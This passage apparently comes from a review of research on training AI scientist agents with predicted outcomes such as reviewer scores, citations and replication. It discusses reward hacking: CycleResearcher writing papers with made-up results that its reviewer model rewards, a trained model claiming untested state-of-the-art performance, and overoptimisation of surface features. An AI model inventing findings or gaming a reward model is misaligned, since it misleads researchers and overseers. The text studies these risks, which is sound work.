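People made the prices vary much more, from 0.35 to 0.90 in the mixed markets, but the forecasts hardly improved. The differences in the table are all small enough to be due to chance.

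Chakravorti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mixed markets consistently matched or outperformed the alternatives, based on mean absolute error, the average distance between the price and the outcome. By that measure, bots alone did better than the mixed market in marketing and education, and people alone did much better in psychology (0.378 against 0.523). Absolute error is also a poor way to judge probabilities because it rewards extreme answers. Across the 30 claims, the mixed markets' average error was 0.454, while answering 100% every time would have given an error of 0.433.

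The cause of the bots' narrow range is uncertain, but Chakravorti and colleagues describe one possibility. If bots treat too many papers as similar to their own, they all trade on every claim and the differences between claims disappear. The team tried to choose settings that avoided this, but judging by the prices, it may not have succeeded.

The bots may still have ranked the claims slightly better than chance. Their prices give an AUC of 0.62, with a standard error of about 0.10. The average price was 0.674 for claims that replicated and 0.658 for claims that failed. GRPO would magnify this gap if a developer used the prices as rewards.

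## Predicting whether an untested idea will work

Replication forecasts concern claims that somebody has already tested once. An AI scientist agent must also choose between ideas before it has any results, and a good forecast at that stage would let it avoid trying the bad ones. The forecast could be about whether reviewers will like the idea, whether the experiment will succeed, or whether the finished work will matter to other researchers. These are separate outcomes, since reviewers may admire a clever method that turns out no better than the standard one, and a method that works may have little influence because few people need it. Kale and colleagues' reward model scores ideas by expected citations, so it predicts only the third outcome.

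### Ratings before and after the work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, tested whether ideas that reviewers like lead to better papers. They took ideas for new ways of prompting language models from an earlier study in which experts had rated them. Some ideas came from human researchers and the rest from an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forty-three researchers named the topics they preferred, and each worked on a randomly assigned idea from one of those topics. Nineteen had human ideas and 24 had machine ideas.

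The participants spent an average of 103 hours on their projects, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then assessed the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from a machine.

| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Machine ideas, before | Machine ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
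| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On all four measures, the machine ideas started significantly higher than the human ideas and fell significantly further. They finished below the human ideas, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 means rejection from a major conference. The team assigned the ideas at random, so the drop is unlikely to be regression to the mean, in which cases picked for their high scores tend to fall back.

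The written reviews suggest a better explanation. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed the method would work and seldom examined the design of the experiments. Reviewers of the papers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs.

Some machine proposals also included experiments that proved impractical. One planned a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer of the resulting paper criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers replaced planned human evaluations in this way for six of the 24 machine ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the study's conclusions. However, an agent can propose an expensive experiment without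 having to run it, so training it with a reward based on the proposal alone may encourage it to plan experiments that are impractical to carry out.

The ratings also failed to show which ideas within each group would do best. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for machine ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement scores on machine ideas, it was −0.32. None of these correlations clearly differs from zero, but the samples are too small to rule out a modest positive relationship (the 95% confidence interval for human ideas runs from about −0.32 to 0.57). Noise in the ratings would also weaken any correlation. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that scientists' ratings of an unchanged idea varied when they rated it again later.

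Perfectly predicting reviewers' ratings of these proposals would therefore have revealed little about the finished papers. The study covers only prompting methods, and ratings may be more informative in other areas. Si and colleagues suggest training reward models on the results of past experiments instead.

### Which of two methods will win?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) built such a predictor in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They used a language model to extract pairs of competing methods from conference papers, along with each method's results on at least three benchmarks (standard tests). The method that won on more benchmarks counted as better. The team then trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to pick the better method from descriptions that left out the results. A search agent supplied summaries of related papers.

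The team chose 1,585 test pairs in which at least one method appeared after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, so that the data would not contain the answers. The search agent could retrieve only older papers. The system picked the winner in 77.0% of pairs, compared with about 52% for GPT-4.1 without the extra training.

Wen and colleagues, like Tong and colleagues, require the same answer when the two methods swap places, so random guessing would score well below 50%. The untrained model's 52%, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than random guessing, may therefore reflect some skill. Part of the improvement may also come from more consistent answers.

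Twenty-five researchers also made predictions for 45 of the pairs, with five people voting on each. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The confidence intervals, roughly 35% to 63% for the researchers and 50% to 77% for the system, overlap considerably. The result shows that experts find the task hard, but it is weaker evidence that the system is better at it.

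Papers usually compare a new method with older ones, and the new method usually wins, so the system could have scored well just by recognising which method was new. Wen and colleagues found that its accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older method had won. They also had a language model suggest other shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and tested 289 of them. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut would have given the right answer and 68.5% on the others. The system may therefore rely partly on such cues, but they do not account for all its success.

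The most relevant test for an AI scientist agent used unpublished ideas from the execution study, about half of them machine-made. The system predicted whether each new method would beat its baseline, the existing method it was tested against. It was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%), with a confidence interval of about 47% to 78%. The proportion of ideas that failed also matters, because always picking the baseline would have done just as well if 21 of the new methods had lost.

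Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, achieved a similar accuracy with a much smaller model. They took 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and asked which idea in each pair would score higher on a particular benchmark. Their trained 8-billion-parameter model was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that reasons before it answers reached 71.35%.

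The training and test ideas in that comparison cover the same years, so the model, like Kale and colleagues', may benefit from hindsight. The team also reports that its models transfer to newer pairs from other fields. However, the main dataset leaves out pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.8 standard deviations, and these close comparisons matter most under GRPO.

A predictor can also learn from experiment logs instead of papers. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, uses over 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models. The experiments took more than 171,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, about 65 hours per record. Knowledge drawn from earlier experiments raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual results by 0.27 for new experiments in the same research environment.

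The researchers also used these predictions to choose which experiments to run when only a fixed number were allowed. Knowledge from the same environment increased the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other environments by 11.6%. A bad forecast in this setting wastes an experiment, but running the experiment reveals the error, which would go undetected if the forecast itself were the reward.

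### Experiments in other sciences

The results are much weaker in the natural sciences. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments from papers published after March 2025. Without web search, fifteen language models answered between 14% and 26% correctly. Experts in the relevant subfields answered about 20% correctly.

These figures include lucky guesses. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice with three or four options, so guessing on those alone would score roughly 10% to 13% overall. The other questions ask for a written answer or a number within an accepted range, which are harder to guess. If some models had seen a few of the papers in training, their real forecasting ability would be even lower than their scores suggest.

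The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. They answered about 5% of questions correctly when they thought only an experiment could settle the matter, and about 80% when they thought the result was clearly predictable. The models scored about 20% regardless of how they rated the result's predictability or their own confidence. If a reward model could identify its unreliable forecasts, a developer could discard them. Sehwag and colleagues found that the models did better on questions that the experts considered predictable, so human judgement could help to select the forecasts worth using.

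An earlier study, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), reached a more optimistic conclusion about neuroscience. It introduced BrainBench, which presents two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings. The model chooses the version with lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model. Models beat neuroscientists, and they were right more often when they were more confident. BrainBench measures confidence by the difference in perplexity between the two versions, whereas SciPredict asks models to rate their own confidence.

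Choosing between two written results is easier than predicting one from the design of an experiment. Wen and colleagues point out that even a model with 7 billion parameters can score above 80% on BrainBench, which asks for this kind of choice. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excel at it. This suggests that a model may be able to do well by using general statistical patterns in scientific writing, without understanding the experiment as a human reader would.

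*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments. The system was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments come from well-known publications, the model may have memorized some of the results. Testing on unpublished studies reduces that risk. The review *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative size of effects across many social-science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than experts.

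Training on raw data may improve such forecasts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million individual responses from 210 experiments. On studies absent from the training data, their best model predicted distributions of answers that were 26% closer to the real ones than the same model's predictions before training.

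### Comparing ideas with later papers

An experiment can succeed without mattering to anyone. Researchers study the third question with backtests, in which they give a model only evidence from before a cutoff date and compare its forecasts with what happened afterwards.

*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 30,000 questions of this kind. In one type, models predict which of four papers from the same 2025 conference will be cited most. Others concern awards, professors' next research topics and benchmark results. Models work offline with a fixed set of files. The team calls the benchmark "semi-verifiable" because citations and awards are observable but only approximate the quality of an idea. The citation questions also allow some hindsight, because the files give older papers' citation counts as of October 2025, after the papers being compared had appeared. Those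 counts may show which subjects had recently become popular.

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task using some of its 98,000 recent AI papers. A model receives the earlier papers that most influenced a real future paper, and must write that paper's title and abstract. GPT-5 then rates how similar the result is to the original, from 1 to 10. GPT-5's attempts averaged 5.64, or 5.86 when it could search the earlier literature, and the researchers report that other judges ranked the models similarly. Submitting one of the influential earlier papers at random would have scored 4.31. The test measures how well a model anticipates what one team did, so a better idea based on the same earlier papers could get a low score.

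The team also simulated a year of research by adding generated papers to the literature used for later ones. The simulated papers were less diverse than real papers from the same period, and grew more similar to earlier simulated ones.

Jiang (2026), in *HindSight*, evaluates generated ideas by looking for similar papers published later. The test compared 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature up to June 2023 with 100 from the same language model without a search. Each idea could match up to 20 papers from the following 30 months, and its score was that of its best match:

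score = 0.6 × citations (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) + 0.4 if the paper appeared at a top conference

An idea with no match received a HindSight score of 0. Ideas from the system with literature search averaged 0.297, and ideas from the system without it averaged 0.119. However, a language model judge rated the two sets almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10). Among the search system's ideas, those the judge considered more novel tended to have lower HindSight scores (rank correlation −0.29).

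Jiang concludes from the negative correlation that language-model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. But an unusual idea is less likely to resemble any published paper, whatever its merits, so the correlation does not establish this. The score also depends little on citations. The search system's median was 0.403, which suggests that a typical idea earned 0.4 for matching a conference paper and almost nothing for that paper's citations.

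The cutoff is also unreliable, because the language model's training data ran to December 2023, six months into the period it was supposed to predict. The model may therefore have been trained on some of the "future" papers, although Jiang treats these six months as a safety margin. Both systems used the same model, so this alone does not explain the difference between them.

### Ideas that nobody pursued

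A more basic problem with all these backtests, which better cutoffs cannot fix, is that an idea has no observed outcome if nobody pursues it. *Proof of Time* asks only about papers that exist, and *PreScience* starts from the sources of a paper that somebody wrote. HindSight gives unpursued ideas a score of 0, as if they had failed, though Jiang acknowledges that this score does not show that an idea is bad.

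A predictor fitted to past research estimates E[Y | x, R = 1], the average outcome Y of ideas with description x that somebody carried out (R = 1). An agent that will carry out its own ideas needs E[Y | x], the average over all ideas with that description, including those that people would have passed over. The two averages are equal only if, among ideas with the same description, researchers' choices are unrelated to how well the ideas would turn out. But researchers try to choose ideas that will work, often using knowledge that the description leaves out.

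This can distort a comparison, for example if conventional and unusual ideas are equally likely to work but researchers pursue only the most promising unusual ones.

| | Conventional ideas | Unusual ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 100 | 100 |
| Would work if someone tried them | 30 | 30 |
| Pursued | 50 | 10 |
| Pursued and worked | 15 | 6 |
| Success rate if unpursued ideas count as failures | 15% | 6% |
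| Success rate among pursued ideas only | 30% | 60% |

Conventional and unusual ideas have the same true success rate, 30%, but counting unpursued ideas as failures makes the conventional ones look better, and leaving them out makes the unusual ones look twice as good. Publication filters the data further, since a failed project may never become a paper.

Random assignment avoids the problem because ideas are then chosen regardless of their prospects. The execution study assigned ideas at random, but this was expensive. Participants were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 each on average, before the cost of computing and reviews. Experiments that an agent can run by itself are easier to assign at random, and a log of them can include failures that papers leave out.

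## Agents already trained on predicted research outcomes

At least three groups have each trained an agent on forecasts of how reviewers or other researchers would receive its work. One agent writes whole papers and the other two write research ideas.

### CycleResearcher

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained two models to work as a pair. The CycleResearcher model writes papers, and CycleReviewer predicts the scores human reviewers would give them.

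CycleReviewer is a version of Mistral-Large-2, a model with 123 billion parameters, trained on the reviews of 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024. It writes several reviews of a paper, beginning with the harshest, and then a senior reviewer's decision. The reward is the average overall score, from 1 to 10. On test papers, its decisions were right 74% of the time, about as often as an individual human reviewer's.

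CycleResearcher comes in versions with 12, 72 and 123 billion parameters. It first learned to write from 12,696 machine-learning papers that conferences had accepted. Given a list of references with their abstracts, it outlines an idea, writes the introduction and method, plans the experiments, and then reports results and conclusions. To speed up training, the team had the model make up the results instead of running the experiments.

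Reinforcement learning then proceeds in rounds:

1. The team takes reference lists from 4,152 recent papers and uses a third of them in each round.
2. CycleResearcher writes three papers for each list.
3. CycleReviewer scores them. The highest-scoring paper becomes the preferred example and the lowest-scoring one the rejected example.
4. Training makes the preferred paper more likely relative to the rejected one, and the updated model writes the papers for the next round.

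For step 4, the team used simple preference optimisation (SimPO) instead of GRPO. If a(y) is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to paper y, the loss for each pair is:

loss = −log σ(β × [a(preferred) − a(rejected)] − γ)

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets the scale, and γ is the margin by which the preferred paper should lead. CycleReviewer's scores are used only to determine which paper is preferred, so a tiny gap between two scores counts as much as a large one. This can also happen under GRPO.

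The model can also reduce the loss by making both papers less likely, as long as the rejected paper's probability falls faster. Weng and colleagues therefore add a second term that directly raises the probability of the preferred paper. Without this term, the model's papers became repetitive and full of errors, and their average score fell to 4.91.

The table gives the results for the 12-billion-parameter version. Three experts in language processing read ten papers from CycleResearcher and ten from the AI Scientist, following ICLR's guidelines. The human score for accepted papers comes from ICLR 2024's own reviewers.

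| Papers | CycleReviewer's average score | Human average score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 4.31 | 3.6 |
| CycleResearcher before reinforcement learning | 5.12 | Not scored |
| CycleResearcher after reinforcement learning | 5.36 | Not scored |
| The same, best of 100 papers | 7.02 | 4.8 |
| Accepted conference papers | 5.69 | 6.4 |

Reinforcement learning raised the papers' score by 0.24 points, as measured by CycleReviewer, the same model that supplied the rewards. Picking the best of 100 papers raised it by another 1.66 points. CycleReviewer scored these selected papers 1.3 points higher than accepted conference papers, but people scored them 1.6 points lower.

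Stricter judging by the experts would explain only part of the discrepancy. They scored the AI Scientist's papers about 0.7 points lower than CycleReviewer did, but CycleResearcher's selected papers 2.2 points lower. CycleReviewer apparently overrated the papers that its own scores had helped to produce and select. All the CycleResearcher papers the experts read were written after reinforcement learning and then selected, so the experts' scores cannot show whether reinforcement learning improved the papers.

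This reward is particularly risky because the results are invented. CycleReviewer cannot distinguish real results from fabricated ones, so CycleResearcher could get a higher score by inventing a more impressive finding. An 8-billion-parameter version of CycleReviewer found only 2% of the errors that Fang and colleagues planted in papers. Training used at most the first 18,000 tokens of each paper, which may have reduced the risk. The human papers that CycleResearcher had learned from averaged 28,000 tokens, so the updates may often have left out the results.

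Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the writer could learn superficial habits that CycleReviewer rewards, because CycleReviewer stays the same while the writer changes. They propose updating both models together, which would require new labels for the generated papers, such as human reviews. They also present one paper whose experiments the AI Scientist did run, using CycleResearcher's idea and design.

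### Scientific Thinker

Tong and colleagues trained Scientific Thinker to propose a follow-up to a paper. The agent reads the paper's title and abstract, reasons about possible directions, and writes a title and abstract for a new study. The training set was 4,000 highly cited papers from January to July 2025.

Scientific Judge can only compare papers in pairs, so the team used a tournament to turn the model's choices into rewards. The agent writes a group of ideas for the same paper, Scientific Judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. GRPO then trains the agent on these rewards as usual.

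If Scientific Judge ranks four ideas consistently, the top-ranked idea wins all three of its comparisons and the others win two, one and none. Their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The average reward is always 0.5, however good or bad the ideas are, so a developer cannot use it to track whether the agent is improving.

The team compared the trained agent's ideas with those of the same model before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro voted on which idea had the higher potential impact. The test used 200 papers from the training period and 200 from later in 2025. The 30-billion-parameter agent won 81.5% of comparisons on the first set of papers and 83.0% on the second. A 4-billion-parameter agent won 76.5% and 76.0%.

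The team also trained both agents with a judge that had never learned from citations. This control shows how much of the improvement came from the citation data. The results for the 30-billion-parameter agent were:

| Judge that supplied the reward | Wins on papers from January–July 2025 | Wins on papers from August–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific Judge | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| The same model without citation training | 73.0% | 70.5% |
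| Difference | 8.5 points | 12.5 points |

An agent that had not improved would win 50% of the time, so the full gain on the first set was 31.5 points. The untrained judge produced 23 of those points, and learning from citations added the other 27% of the gain. On the later papers, the untrained judge produced 20.5 of 33 points, and learning from citations added the other 38%. Across all 400 papers, learning from citations added 10.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 16.

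The win rates against the original model also give an estimate of how the two trained agents would do against each other, if each agent has a fixed strength and the odds of winning equal the ratio of the two strengths. On the first set, the odds of beating the original model were 4.4 to 1 with Scientific Judge as the reward and 2.7 to 1 with the untrained judge. The ratio of these odds is 1.6, so the agent trained with Scientific Judge would win about 62% of direct comparisons. The same calculation gives 67% for the later papers.

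The untrained judge may have been so effective because it could already predict, to some extent, which research attracts citations. But it may also have favored the same kinds of ideas as the three models that evaluated the results. Language models are trained on similar text, so an agent trained to get high ratings from one may produce ideas that the others also rate highly.

The evaluation also compared Scientific Thinker's ideas with those of the three models used as judges. Its ideas won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2's, 58.5% with GLM-5's and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro's. In each comparison, one of the three votes came from the competing model, which may have lowered Scientific Thinker's win rates if models favour their own writing.

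### A reward from predicted citation levels

Kale and colleagues began with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. They first used supervised training, in which the model learned to reproduce the idea from a real paper when given that paper's research goal. Reinforcement learning followed, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO. For each goal, the model wrote four ideas, and the reward model predicted a citation level from 0 to 4 for each. The reward is:

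r = (predicted level / 4) × 5

If the predicted levels are 2, 2, 3 and 4, one training step works as follows:

| Idea | Predicted level | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2.50 | −0.94 | −0.90 |
| Second | 2 | 2.50 | −0.94 | −0.90 |
| Third | 3 | 3.75 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5.00 | 1.56 | 1.51 |

The mean reward is about 3.44 and the standard deviation is 1.04. Training makes the wording of the third and fourth ideas more likely, with five times as much weight on the fourth, and makes the wording of the first two less likely. The first two receive the same reward even if one came close to level 3. When all four ideas fall in the same level, they receive the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. The reward model also estimates a probability for each level, so a reward based on the average level under those probabilities would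 have been more precise.

The test used 7,472 research goals held out of training. For each goal, a judge model was given the goal, the idea from the real paper and a generated idea, and judged whether the generated idea was impactful relative to the real one. The table shows the share of generated ideas that passed.

| Judge | Original model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
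|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 27.30% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 59.53% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 4.80% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 26.61% | 51.66% |

All three judges rated the final model well above the original, so the improvement doesn't depend on any one judge. The percentages themselves mean little, because the final model's success rate was 20% according to one judge and 82% according to another. Supervised training slightly lowered the majority-vote success rate, which is not surprising, since it trained the model to imitate ideas from papers at every citation level, including those with almost no citations.

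Kale and colleagues compare these three versions of the model but do not include a control in which the reward comes from a model without citation training, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 30.66% to 51.66% came from the citation data. In Tong and colleagues' experiment, which included such a control, most of the gain did not come from the citation data.

The team also reports a weighted score, in which each success earns 1 to 5 points depending on the citation level of the real paper. This score could have shown whether the model outdid influential papers or only obscure ones, but either the weights or the counts must differ from what the paper describes. The final model succeeded on 3,860 goals by majority vote. Even if these were the goals with the least-cited papers, it would average about 0.93 points per goal, but the reported average is 0.763.

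### What changed in the ideas

Kale and colleagues find that the original model's ideas tend to be abstract, and that supervised training makes them better organised but still fairly generic. After reinforcement learning, the ideas more often specify components and their interactions and constraints.

One example concerns face anti-spoofing, which means detecting attempts to fool a face-recognition system. The goal was to do this using colour, infrared and depth images, without many labelled examples. The original model's proposal was to process each type of image separately, combine the results and pre-train on unlabelled data. The final model's proposal was a named system, MAViT, with a module for extracting features, another for combining them, two pre-training tasks and two-stage fine-tuning.

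The final model also wrote that its method, MAViT, achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". Nobody had built or tested MAViT, and the model didn't name the datasets.

The added detail could be useful because it would make the MAViT proposal easier to implement and test. But a model can name modules and training stages without any evidence that they would work. Kale and colleagues attribute the judge's favourable verdict on this idea to its concrete components. The judge also read the claim about performance, so the example cannot show how much that claim influenced the verdict.

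It is also unclear where the claim came from. The team tried to remove empirical results from the ideas used in training, so the reward model should have had little chance to associate such claims with citations. Some results may have remained, or the model may have learned to make such claims from abstracts in its earlier training data. The version with only supervised training already wrote that its framework "demonstrates a comprehensive enhancement", which suggests that such claims began before reinforcement learning.

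The team could run two inexpensive checks. It could compare how many ideas claim results before and after reinforcement learning. It could also delete those claims and score the ideas again. If the scores fell, training would be encouraging the model to invent results.

Scientific Thinker may have the same problem, since it writes abstracts for studies that have not taken place.

### Selecting ideas without training the agent

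Li and Jacobson used MIRAI only to choose the best of 32 proposals written by Claude Haiku, which they did not train. Each proposal combined an older paper with a recent one. The older papers were from 2016–2021 and in the top 1% of their fields by PageRank. The recent ones were from 2026 and in the top 5% of the same field by MIRAI's predicted PageRank.

The team chose 32 proposals as a compromise. Selection would make little difference with fewer, but they feared that if there were many more, the winner would score well because of superficial features of the text that MIRAI happens to reward.

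A second version of the pipeline used Claude Haiku instead of MIRAI to choose both the recent papers and the winning proposal. The version without selection picked the recent paper at random. Both GPT-5.4 and MIRAI compared the results over 300 trials. GPT-5.4 could also return a tie, so its percentages do not add up to 100.

| Comparison | GPT-5.4's verdict | MIRAI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAI's selection against no selection | 48.3% to 36.0% | 100% to 0% |
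| Claude Haiku's selection against no selection | 69.7% to 16.0% | 79.0% to 21.0% |
| MIRAI's selection against Claude Haiku's | 22.0% to 62.0% | 96.3% to 3.7% |

MIRAI was bound to favour its own selections, since they were the ones it had scored highest out of 32. GPT-5.4 strongly preferred Claude Haiku's selections, even for significance, the criterion on which MIRAI's selections had most clearly beaten unselected proposals. The second row is the most informative because MIRAI had no part in producing those proposals, yet its judgement that selection had improved them matched GPT-5.4's.

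*AlphaResearch* (2025) similarly uses predicted review scores to filter out weak ideas. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2024, and it correctly classified 72% of ideas from ICLR 2025 as good or bad.

### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if the judge shares the preferences that shaped the work. The clearest case is CycleResearcher, because CycleReviewer both supplied its rewards and evaluated the results. The other experiments used separate judges, but these were also language models. None of the experiments tracked whether other researchers cited the ideas, and only CycleResearcher put any into practice, in a single example.

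The developers took several precautions. Tong and colleagues used judges from three companies and included seed papers published after the training period. Kale and colleagues used three judges, all from OpenAI, and trained the reward model and the generator on data from different papers, so that the generator could not benefit from goals the reward model had memorised. They also gave the judges a real idea for comparison. Li and Jacobson used a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the proposals, and showed the judge each pair in both orders.

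Using several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 22% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 30% of the time. Adding more judges would not correct a preference they all share, such as one for technical detail or confident claims.

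Testing an agent on new seed papers and research goals can show that it has learned to do more than repeat ideas from its training, but not that its new ideas are good.

Reference ideas are more promising, because each comes from a paper with a known citation count. But the judges must still recognise which ideas will attract citations, and they may be poor at it. When Kale and colleagues had GPT-4o, one of the three judges, predict citation levels, its rank correlation was only 0.354, compared with 0.756 for their reward model. A judge that forecasts less accurately than the reward model cannot reliably detect when the reward model has gone wrong.

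The developers acknowledge much of this. Tong and colleagues say that without experiments, their evaluation may not reflect the ideas' potential impact, and they suggest carrying out some of the ideas. Kale and colleagues say that their judges may have biases about style, and they call the evaluation an approximation of scientific usefulness. Li and Jacobson propose following the generated abstracts over time.

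Expert readers would be an improvement, as CycleResearcher's results show, but they would not solve the problem for untested ideas. In Si and colleagues' execution study, experts' ratings of proposals were poor predictors of how the finished projects turned out.

### Other targets for training

Two other projects train idea generators without forecasting how well the ideas will do. *IdeaScientist* (2026) trains separate models to find gaps in the literature, propose ideas and write reports. Their rewards include a general quality score, a comparison with reference material, and a measure of whether the models cite the right papers. *IdeaScientist* also reports that the gap-finding model's reward had almost no correlation with the length of an attempt (r = −0.024), which is some evidence that the model was not earning reward by writing more. A similar check would be useful for agents trained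 on predicted citations.

*Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) uses supervised training to teach a model to write proposals that resemble later research, and scores them by how closely they do. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the training examples helped further, with an overall improvement of 10.6%. However, a proposal can resemble later research without being a good idea.

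*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses DAPO to train an agent to propose changes to the way a language model is trained. Testing every proposal would require a separate training run, so the reward depends on how much a "research world model" predicts each change would help, based on records of earlier experiments. The reward also accounts for how much results vary between runs with different random seeds, which should make the agent less likely to pursue differences that could be due to chance.

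Developers could run a sample of the agent's proposals to see whether the predicted improvements were real, then use the results to correct the world model during training.

No published experiment appears to have used predicted replication as a reward. The closest is *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026), which trained Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent, to reproduce published work with the help of coding agents. A judge model scores each attempt against criteria it generates automatically, and the researchers report that its scores agree with human assessments. Faraday did better than Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not seen in training. Its reward depends on how well it carried out the replication, whereas a predicted-replication reward would depend on how likely the agent's own findings were to hold up. Such a reward would currently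 give an agent little to learn from, because the best automated systems can barely tell which human findings will replicate.

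## What happens to a forecast when an agent optimises it

A forecast can be accurate on past papers and still make a poor reward. *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) applies Goodhart's law to citations, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The same argument about predicted research outcomes has four premises. Choosing work by its score favours work that the predictor overrates. Features that accompany success do not always cause it. Training moves the agent's work away from the papers that the predictor learned from. A good forecast of one outcome carries little information about the others. Each premise has an objection, and the first is less damaging than it sounds.

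### Choosing the best of many drafts

Suppose a developer measures each draft's predicted score and true value in standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose also that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Drafts with a score of s then have an average true value of ρs. If the agent writes n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

expected true value = ρ × m(n)

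Here m(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 drafts, it is about 2.5. Selecting with a perfect forecast would therefore give a draft about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, while a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 would give one about 1.25 better.

The chosen draft has only half the benefit predicted by its score, but it is still much better than a typical draft. This shortfall need not mislead anyone, because a well-calibrated forecaster would report the expected value of 1.25 instead of the score of 2.5. Under these assumptions, as long as the correlation is positive, writing more drafts always helps and selection cannot make the work worse.

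This reassuring result depends on the bell curve. Suppose instead that one draft in 100 has a feature, such as an invented finding, that adds nothing to its value but lets it outscore every draft without the feature.

| Drafts | Average top score, bell curve | True value of the chosen draft, bell curve (ρ = 0.5) | True value when 1 draft in 100 has the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
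| 25 | 1.97 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.37 | 0.41 |

In the last column, the chosen draft improves as the batch grows to about 25 drafts and then gets worse, because a larger batch is more likely to include a draft with the feature. With several hundred drafts it improves again, because the developer is then choosing the best of several drafts that all have the feature. The decline is a simple case of overoptimisation, which means continuing to raise the predicted score after the real outcome has stopped improving. Li and Jacobson limited themselves to 32 proposals because of a similar worry.

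The forecast's overall correlation would hardly reveal the problem, because 99% of drafts behave normally.

### Features that accompany success

A predictor learns which features went with success in papers that people wrote. In those papers, the features occur together. A well-funded team may have both better data and more time for polishing, and a team with a strong result can write a confident abstract. An agent, however, can write a confident abstract without having a strong result.

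Suppose substance and polish have a correlation of 0.6 in human papers, only substance affects the outcome, and the predictor's only input is polish. Its best forecast for a paper with polish z is 0.6z, in standard deviations. If the agent raises its paper's polish by three standard deviations and changes nothing else, the forecast rises by 1.8 and the outcome doesn't change. Testing the predictor on more human papers would not reveal this problem, because polish and substance are correlated in those papers too.

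Dougherty and Horne cite research linking citation counts to the length of a paper's title, colons and hyphens in the title, the size of the author's social network, and whether the topic is "hot". An agent can easily add a colon to a title without improving the research.

However, some of these features may actually cause the outcome. Working on a hot topic probably attracts citations, since more people are writing papers that could cite the work. Reviewers may prefer polished papers. When the agent exploits features like these, the forecast stays accurate and the developer gets the citations or acceptances that the reward was meant to produce. The fault then lies in choosing those outcomes as the target.

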